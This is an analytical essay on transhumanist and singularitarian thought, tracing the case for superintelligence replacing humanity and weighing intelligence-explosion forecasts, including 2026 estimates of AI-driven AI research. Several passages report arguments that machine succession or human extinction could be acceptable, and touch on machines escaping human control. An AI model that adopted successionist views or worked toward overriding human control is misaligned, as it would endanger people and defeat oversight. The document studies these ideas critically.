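# Singularitarians, Transhumanists and the Idea That Superintelligence Should Replace Humanity

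## What singularitarians and transhumanists believe, and where the beliefs came from

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. Singularitarianism grew out of it during the 1990s and focuses more narrowly on the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that people can no longer foresee or control human affairs. Singularitarians believe the singularity is possible and desirable, and they work to bring it about well. The founding texts of both movements describe a better future for humans, but some people in and around the movements expect machines to replace humanity, and some of those people would welcome it.

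In most accounts the trigger for the singularity is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, but writers have never settled on one definition of the singularity itself. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected humans to create such an intellect and thought that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was interested in the point past which we cannot predict events because minds cleverer than ours decide them. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known populariser of the idea, identified the singularity in *Reinventing Humanity* (2006) with the arrival of a world in which people can “live as long as we choose”. Machines far cleverer than any human could therefore bring about Vinge's singularity but not Kurzweil's if they killed everybody.

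The word “posthuman” is similarly loose. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, biologically or by design, whose capacities are no longer human. More (2001), in a glossary of the movement's vocabulary, had in mind persons who programme and construct themselves and are “potentially immortal”. Including descent by design makes the term much broader than More's usage, because it then covers a machine whose only tie to humanity is that humans built it.

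### Enhancement, merger and succession

Discussions of the singularity often conflate three very different outcomes. The mildest is enhancement, in which people improve their own bodies and minds. In *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, Vita-More (1983, last revised in 2020) treats ageing as a disease and calls for augmenting the body and brain. Many of the means are fairly ordinary. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) listed prosthetics, genetic screening of embryos, and drugs for memory and mood among the technologies that already existed or would arrive within a few decades. He held that transhumanism does not depend on anything more radical.

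A further step is merging with technology. Vakanski's teaching notes at the University of Idaho describe Kurzweil's version, in which people join their biology to their technology and so transcend their biological nature while remaining human. The most complete form of merger is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind from brain to computer. Bostrom describes a procedure in which technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, rebuild its network of neurons from the scan, and run it on a powerful computer. He adds that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive.

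In succession, machines take over as the leading form of life, and humanity either lives on in a lesser position or dies out. This does not require humans to become something else. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* rightly lists replacement by machines and merger with them as separate scenarios.

Enhancement, merger and succession would have different consequences for a person alive today. With enhancement, she still exists and remembers more. With merger, she survives only if a mind can move from one medium to another, which is a disputed philosophical claim. Succession does not depend on her survival. The vocabulary tends to hide these differences, and Vinge's phrase about the end of the human era fits all three. He allowed that superhuman intelligence could come from computers or networks that “wake up”, from intimate links between brain and machine, or from biological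 improvement of the brain. She could take either of the last two routes herself, but the first need not involve her.

### From Huxley to the Extropians

Bostrom traces the wish to exceed human limits as far back as the Epic of Gilgamesh, but the word “transhumanism” is recent. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, appears to have been the first to use it, in his book *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). Huxley thought the human species could transcend itself as a whole, with “man remaining man”.

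In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) points out that Huxley's essay contains no technology. Huxley wanted “techniques of spiritual development”. Farman also finds in the essay the idea that the universe is becoming conscious of itself, with human beings as its agents. He argues that later transhumanists took this idea to its conclusion when they imagined humanity yielding to computers. The two ideas are similar, but that seems weak evidence that the later one came from Huxley. By Farman's own account, Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them), wrote about “transhumanity” in 1972 without referring to Huxley.

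The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, published a book about the related term “transhuman” in 1989. He used it to mean a transitional human, a link to the posthuman era, whose signs included prostheses, plastic surgery, intensive use of telecommunications and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom remarks that FM-2030 never satisfactorily explained why a nose job and frequent flying would bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

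By then a movement was forming in California around Max More, a philosopher who had emigrated from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, whose title they meant as the opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom judges that its email list mattered more than its conferences, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. The group was also partly a social club, and The Observer (1995) reported that it had T-shirts, a greeting (“Upward and Outward!”) and a special handshake. More has since claimed, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that most current transhumanism grew from the Extropians. He has an interest in that claim, but Bostrom's history gives the group similar importance. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) described Extropianism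 as one “brand” of transhumanist thinking rather than the whole field.

More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. In 1990 he defined it as a class of philosophies that seek to continue and speed up “the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form”. Huxley wanted man to remain man, but More's wording leaves open whether the intelligent life that goes on will be us. More clearly hoped to go with it, since his glossary defines an Extropian as someone who seeks, among other things, to live indefinitely long, but a reader could accept his definition of transhumanism without sharing that hope. Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*, a post to a mailing list, gave a plainer definition for use in conversation, in which the beneficiaries are clearly human. He wrote that people are able to “overcome our biological limitations” by technical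 means and ought to do so.

### The Transhumanist Declaration

Early in 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to serve transhumanists of all political views and make the subject academically respectable. More was still signing as president of the Extropy Institute in December 2001, so Farman cannot be right that the institute's dissolution led to the new association.

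The association's members needed a statement that both libertarians and social democrats could sign. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) was the result, and its twenty-two authors included More, Pearce and Bostrom. Others have since revised the text, and the board of Humanity+, as the association is now called, adopted the current version in 2009. The declaration's signatories hope to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. They favour wide personal choice about enhancement. They also warn that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of everything we value, and they want work to reduce existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future) to be an urgent, well-funded priority.

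The seventh clause matters most for succession. It opens “We advocate the well-being of all sentience”, which it says includes people, animals and “any future artificial intellects, modified life forms, or other intelligences” that science may produce. This gives a conscious machine a claim to moral concern, but nothing in the Declaration gives it a claim to take our place. Someone who wants to argue for replacement can start from the clause but has to add a further premise, for instance that the machine's well-being would be so much greater than ours that it should come first.

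### From believer to activist: the Singularitarian Principles

According to the *Lexicon of Terms*, an unsigned transhumanist glossary, the Extropian Mark Plus coined “Singularitarian” in 1991 for “one who believes the concept of a Singularity”. Plus did little with the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar who took part in the Extropians' list, wanted to name a movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky recalled this in a remark kept in the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, the announcement of a restricted mailing list, already described Singularitarians as people who wanted to bring the Singularity about “as fast as possible”. They were to use the list for specific projects and immediate choices, and to hold their futuristic debates elsewhere.

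Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then made the change of meaning explicit. A Singularitarian was now “one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity”. He wrote nine principles, and treated four of them as definitional:

- Singularity: the adherent has some vision of the event, whether a modest one of rapid economic growth or one in which every human becomes a god. Yudkowsky thought the choice between them should make little difference to what people did.
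- Activism: belief is not enough. He graded commitment in rough percentages, with 25% for helping when an occasion happens to arise, 50% for looking for occasions, and 80% for planning and creating them.
- Ultratechnology: the singularity is a natural event that people trigger with technology, and neither a miracle nor a destiny. A religious motive is acceptable so long as it stays out of the engineering.
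- Globalism: the adherent wants the singularity for everyone and is willing to share the fate of the majority, whatever that turns out to be.

Under globalism, someone who wants to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind would count, for Yudkowsky, as a posthumanist and not a Singularitarian. But someone who believes that the singularity will exterminate humanity “and go on to better things” can still be a Singularitarian, provided they expect it to exterminate them too. The definition therefore already had room for people who accepted human extinction.

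The other five principles describe opinions that Yudkowsky took to be common among Singularitarians, and a person could reject any of them and still be called one. Apotheosis is the hope of endless growth for every human being, which he was careful not to promise. Intelligence is respect for minds that may discover moral arguments as far beyond us as ours are beyond a Neanderthal. Independence means that each adherent pursues the goal as his own and owes obedience to nobody in the movement, including Yudkowsky. Nonsuppression means not trying to block other people's technologies. He applied this even to nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), which he expected to cause a short global war. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that public fear of one technology would spread to the rest.

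Under the heading "Solidarity", he argued that humanity would have the best chance of survival if it created the singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would only condemn people now living to die of old age. He then considered the worst case, which he called the “Shiva-Singularity”, in which any superintelligence was certain to exterminate us. He wrote that even this might be a goal all humanity could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him “significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar”. He ranked this outcome far below Apotheosis, and he later turned against the document's haste. The passage is an unusually frank early statement of the case for replacement, and he wrote it while thinking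 of his own death and his grandparents' lives.

The word "singularitarian" did not keep its activist meaning. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the subject to a much larger audience, and the later book defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism*, last edited in 2013, applies the term to any attitude or belief that favours a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists should relabel themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

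### Labels that overlap

The term "AI successionism" dates from the 2020s and refers to the view that AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. The view is older than the term, as the Shiva-Singularity shows, and so is the suspicion that transhumanists secretly hold it. In 1996, Dale Carrico coined a joking word for the idea that the singularity would wipe out everyone outside the movement and that some transhumanists would be pleased. The *Lexicon of Terms* has an entry for the word, which treats the idea as a mistake.

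Many transhumanists plainly thought it would be bad for machines to destroy humanity. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that building a machine capable of destroying the human race, without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features, could count as a crime against humanity. Transhumanists also don't have to expect a singularity. Bostrom reported that some thought sudden and dramatic change from AI would probably never come. Singularitarians vary as much. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer whose business card carries the word “singularitarian” uses it for a set of views about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI without the narrowness of the specialised systems then in use. The same writer's recommendations, in Transpolitica's *The principles in depth*, aim at results “profoundly positive for humanity”.

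Successionism, in turn, does not depend on human enhancement. A successionist could refuse every drug, implant and upload and think enhancement a distraction, because what matters on this view is the quality of the minds that come after us. Farman borrows a distinction between carbon-based and silicon-based transhumanism that captures part of this difference. But he also presents the eventual obsolescence of flesh-and-blood humans as part of transhumanism's core argument, which is too sweeping. That claim describes one strand well, but not the Declaration, which calls for longer and better lives and for protection against extinction.

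### The four beliefs behind the case for replacement

People who welcome replacement usually rely on some combination of four beliefs: it will happen, they may survive it, what follows will be better, and nobody should resist it. All four appear in some form in Yudkowsky's text of 2000, which is one reason to discuss them together, but they are logically separate and play different roles in the argument.

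Predicting superhuman intelligence does not imply welcoming it. Vinge was confident that it was coming, but he also asked whether people could avoid it and how they might survive if they could not. The hope of personal survival makes the prospect easier to bear, but it fits poorly with the idea of replacement, since someone who expects to live on as a machine is counting on merger. The moral claim, that our successors would be better or more valuable than we are, is the only one of the four beliefs that gives a reason to want succession for its own sake. It matters most if people can stop the machines, because advocates of succession then have to show that what follows would be worth the loss of humanity. If the last belief is right and nobody can stop them, whether their rule would be good is mostly a question about how to feel.

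## The forecast that machine intelligence will overtake humans

Of the four beliefs, the forecast is the easiest to check against ordinary evidence, because its proponents gave reasons for it and several gave dates. Some described a mechanism by which clever machines design cleverer ones. This would explain why progress might run away once machines match humans, but it doesn't predict when they will. Others took a trend, usually the falling price of computing power, and extended it until machines matched the human brain. This gives a date but no particular reason for progress to run away afterwards.

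### A machine that designs better machines

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably “not take long to outstrip our feeble powers” (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject). The statistician I. J. Good (1962) described how this might happen. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more on one with that of a baby, and a little more again on a “baby Newton”. They could teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected “an explosive development in science” to follow.

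*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) contains the famous version of the argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

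A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task is, by definition, better than humans at designing machines. That does not guarantee that each new machine will improve on the last by as much as the last improved on its own designer. If the improvements shrink, the process may peter out. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but most of the later dispute is about whether the improvements would shrink.

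### Dates from computing power

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's mechanism and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He admitted that enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, so he was more specific, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

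Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case existing hardware might have been ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected that chip performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware required.

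The figure of ten to forty years came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based a revised estimate of the computing power needed on the retina, a part of the brain whose function is fairly well understood. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

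Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue, which roughly equalled Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's special chips worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison does very little to confirm his estimate. The estimate also assumes efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and he accepted that it was probably too low for simulating the neurons one by one.

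Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain changed. In the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got one trillion operations a second, which he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he was scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, and got 10 trillion, in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion, in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. The estimate had grown a hundredfold, and the expected date was more than forty years later. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, well after the hardware matched the brain.

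Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up exponentially because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. He held that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He plotted 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century and found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy had doubled every three years at first, then every two, and by 2001 every year. He regarded Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as only the fifth technology in this series, and he expected it to end by 2019 without halting the growth.

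Kurzweil assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. That figure treats each decade as running throughout at the rate it reaches only at its end, whereas smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters to his case. The premise that progress doubles is a bigger problem, because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress. His best-known dates appear in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text hosted by the University of Southern California. He expects an AI to match the full range of human abilities by 2029, and people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He ties that merger to his hope of living indefinitely.

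### How the dates have fared

The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had forecast. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) noted that a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, and that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the hardware argument behind it. The thirty years Vinge allowed ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 and Kurzweil's date of 2029 have not yet passed. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

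Critics questioned early on whether faster computers would be enough to bring about machine intelligence. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET 1998), Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress in AI really depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else would speed up the field. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the effects of an intelligence explosion, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that Moore's Law would not solve.

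Hardware and software have both mattered a great deal, so recent figures favour neither side outright. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The growth in training computation is much faster than the yearly doubling in Moravec's price trend, so developers must also have spent far more money. Moravec had expected that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when “millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available”.

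### The mathematics of an explosion

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil accepted that his growth rates stay finite. The strict mathematical singularity needs something stronger. Chalmers quotes a version from Yudkowsky's essay of 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

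2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. In general, if the first generation takes T years and each later one takes a fixed fraction q of the time before it, the total is T/(1 − q). If q is 0.9 and the first generation still takes two years, the total is twenty years. If q is 1 or more, the total has no finite limit.

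Even if each machine designs a more intelligent one forever, intelligence need not grow without limit. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on forever. The total gain is only about 21%. Speed is also different from intelligence. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of its own time, would arrive at any human insight. Physics sets limits too, since a machine with finite energy cannot compute infinitely fast. But Chalmers seems right to reply that these physical limits may lie very far above the human level, and a process that stopped there would still have overtaken us.

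A simple equation covers the possible cases:

dI/dt = cI^r

In the equation dI/dt = cI^r, I is the level of machine intelligence, c is a constant and r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own improvement. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, cI^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as I rises, so the machines keep improving but each doubling takes longer. If r equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises with I, and I reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/((r − 1)c) if I starts at 1. Yudkowsky's halving series corresponds to r = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

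The table gives the value of I when it starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

| r | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite |

After two years the three paths are almost impossible to tell apart, and noise in the data would hide the remaining differences. Estimates of r based on a short stretch of rapid progress are therefore unreliable. The value of r could also change. If it exceeded 1 for a while and then dropped, a burst of acceleration would end in ordinary growth.

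### Chalmers's premises, and where to deny them

Chalmers set the argument out so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. By “AI” he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, by “AI+” one more intelligent than any human, and by “AI++” one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
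2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

“Before long” means within centuries and “soon after” means within decades, a far more cautious forecast than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Every line also includes the condition “absent defeaters”. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

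Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. An opponent can reply that something non-physical drives human thought, which Chalmers thinks unlikely but not settled, or that evolution needed enormous luck. The philosopher John Searle's objection, that a perfect imitation of a thinker might still lack understanding, does not undermine the premise if intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly observe that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

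The extension premise depends on how the first human-level system is created. A program that learns can usually learn more, or learn by a better method. Emulating a brain more accurately only gives a more accurate copy of the same brain, and improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Chalmers expects emulation to help researchers find a method that they can improve. An opponent would have to claim that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached that limit.

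Good's argument supports the amplification step, which Chalmers sees as the most promising place to challenge the argument. The step needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain in the next generation, and gains keep shrinking at that rate, the sequence stalls well short of superintelligence. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability among people, such as between Turing and an average person, have large effects on what they design. This is weak support for the thesis because it compares individuals at a single moment and does not show that further improvements stay within reach after the easy ones have been made.

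Critics have also objected to the word “intelligence.” On the IEET website, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers, in a talk, refused to define even AI, let alone AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define all three, but only by comparison with people and by assuming a single scale of intelligence. He concedes that the choice of scale matters, because a process that explodes on one scale may not explode on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

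He answers the charge of vagueness by dropping intelligence from the argument. The argument still works with any capacity, such as programming, that improves the ability to make systems with more of that capacity, provided that the things we care about grow along with it. But nobody knows how closely skill in programming corresponds to skill in science, diplomacy or war, and a runaway improvement in programming alone would not produce an intellect that beats us at virtually everything.

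Chalmers nevertheless thought deliberate choices were the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating successors. This doubt differs from the technical ones and puts him at odds with people such as Kurzweil and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who treat the outcome as inevitable.

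### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

For decades, economists have studied the proportionality question by asking how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. Nine researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, apply this work to AI. Their measure is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output of new ideas rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, with the number of researchers held fixed. It corresponds to r. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, and steady progress has needed ever more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same when people do the research.

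But automated research adds a second channel. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. The condition for acceleration that sustains itself becomes:

direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

If the direct effect were 0.4, for example, the product in brackets would have to exceed 0.6. The historical evidence for diminishing returns therefore does not settle the matter, but it means AI has to make up the shortfall. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, because more contributors can work in parallel and reuse what others have done.

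Bottlenecks could also slow AI progress. An AI that writes excellent code still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips, and perhaps for people to choose which experiments are worth running. Scarce data could hold up training too. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model takes two processes and AI can speed up only one of them. If the two initially cost the same and AI makes that one free, overall efficiency only doubles. Growth speeds up for a while, but is then limited by the other process.

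They reply that capable AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data. These economic feedback loops are slower and run into limits on power and capital. In their equations, AI can also become excellent at improving algorithms without improving much at the tasks that make up most of the economy. Its ability to improve algorithms could then accelerate on its own, producing a much smaller event than the one Vinge described.

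### AI research on AI in 2026

The argument about r used to be almost entirely theoretical, but it is now partly empirical because AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this feedback already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration requires a product above 1:

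- The return to research, meaning growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both roughly triple each year on their figures, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 using an index of AI performance from the research organisation Epoch AI.
- The response of research effort to capability, which is the hardest to measure.

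The last number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that a gain of one point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Their rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives 9% for the period since coding agents arrived. That makes the product about 0.6, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger.

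This is the best single estimate of where the forecast stands, but the paper stresses that both its data and its model are uncertain. Its table of earlier estimates shows that the result depends heavily on one input. One of those estimates has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, instead of threefold, once every stage of development is counted. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which the present 9% would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

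The gains that engineers report are also hard to interpret. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model reported about four times. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Engineers can feel much faster even if the overall pace of discovery changes by less, because time saved on code may go into waiting for experiments.

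Tests on a narrower task have given modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* covers a study based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 version, and they made only small contributions. That version was already highly optimised, so the test was demanding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) turns the common description of AI as picking low-hanging fruit into a literal model of apple picking, to measure how much an automated picker adds.

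Some of the disagreement is over definitions. METR's (2026) note on the study points out that some commentators count any feedback from AI to AI development as "recursive self-improvement", while others require growth faster than exponential, and still others require full autonomy. By the loosest definition, it has been under way for some time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) distinguishes AI that demonstrably helps with research from a reliable and sustained loop with little human direction, and treats the latter as unproven. METR does not regard the case for any of the bottlenecks as overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". That seems a fair reading of the evidence. An intelligence explosion has not yet been demonstrated, but the idea is no longer purely speculative.

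### Overtaking, survival and value

Even if the forecast is right and r turns out to be 2, the equation doesn't predict the machines' goals or what will happen to people, because it has no term for either. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all made the forecast but drew different conclusions from it. Good opened his paper by claiming that “the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine”. Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to look like “transcendent servants” to people who stay biological.

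Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after the ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was “docile enough” to explain how they could control it. Vinge quotes the whole sentence, but Chalmers's quotation ends just before the condition. To predict either extinction or safety from the forecast that machines will overtake humans, one has to add a claim about the machines' goals and our ability to control them.

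Chalmers declined to settle the separate question of whether the outcome would be good. He thought that replacing humans entirely would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could call it good, as Moravec does when he describes robots as our heirs.

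## Living for ever as a machine

Some people may want superintelligence because they themselves do not want to die, and they think only a much cleverer intellect could find a remedy in time. As a private motive, this hope helps to explain who joins the movement and why. It can also be the basis of an argument that people now alive should accept a dangerous technology because they will otherwise die anyway. Kurzweil is the best-known example of the motive, and Bostrom has recently given the argument its most careful form.

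Transhumanists propose three routes to what they call “immortality”, according to *The desire to upload*, a theological dissertation (Villegas, 2023): slowing the biology of ageing, replacing the body with mechanical parts, and reproducing the mind in a computer. The sociologist James Hughes, whom Villegas cites, thinks they mostly use the word as hyperbole for a very long life. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to repair the cellular damage that causes ageing, does not claim that this would end death.

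Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that rate never rose with age, they would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average, but half of them would die within about 1,000 years. Only a mind that could be copied and stored would survive such accidents, which is one reason why people who want to live for ever are so interested in computers.

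### Kurzweil's stages

Kurzweil's plan has several stages, and each is supposed to keep a person alive until the next becomes available. He and Terry Grossman wrote a book of personal longevity techniques subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Its reasoning is what de Grey calls longevity escape velocity. If research adds more than a year to a person's remaining life for every year that passes, she never runs out of time, so she only needs to be in reasonable health when the sequence begins. Nobody knows whether the advances would come that fast. Villegas notes that transhumanists pursue medical and digital methods in parallel because they can't predict the breakthroughs.

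*Immortality through AI?* (Faruque, 2026), an Islamic philosophical critique, traces the programme through Kurzweil's books. In the next stage, microscopic robots would repair cells, reverse ageing and connect the brain to computers, and Kurzweil expects this merging of brain and computer to speed up in the 2030s. He doesn't think repair will be enough. Following Moravec, he considers protein a poor building material, because it works only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is easily damaged by radiation. On this view, even a genetically engineered superhuman would be inferior to an advanced robot.

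In the last stage people leave the biological body behind. They would keep their minds as files and move them to better hardware. Staying alive would depend on making frequent backups, and anyone who neglected them might have to go back to an earlier version of themselves. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil also finds this attractive because his brain learns too slowly, forgets too easily and holds fears he can't delete, whereas he could edit a mind that ran on a computer.

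Kurzweil also hopes that AI will let him recreate his dead father, whose papers he has kept. Villegas distinguishes three possible meanings of digital immortality: a chatbot that nobody would think conscious, a perfect but static copy of a person, and a conscious person who can go on changing. A program trained on the father's papers could be the first of these and might greatly comfort Kurzweil. But nobody scanned the father's brain, so everything he never wrote down or told anyone would be guesswork. Recreating him is a much weaker form of survival than the one Kurzweil wants for himself.

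### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The last stage works only if a person can survive the move from brain to computer. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) contains the best-known argument that this is possible. In it, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake. It scans a thin layer at the surface of her brain and writes a program that behaves exactly as that layer does. The patient has a button that lets her switch between the living tissue and the program. Once she can't tell them apart, the surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the layer beneath. In the end the skull is empty, the patient's thoughts run on a computer, and the computer takes control of a new body.

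At no point does she seem to die. Someone who denies that she survived must say which layer's removal killed her, or claim that she died gradually while telling the surgeon that she felt fine. If she did survive, she cannot be the tissue, because the tissue is gone. Moravec and Kurzweil conclude that a person survives wherever the pattern of their mental life continues, whatever it runs on. Kurzweil calls this view “patternism” and supports it by observing that our bodies constantly replace their own matter while we remain the same people.

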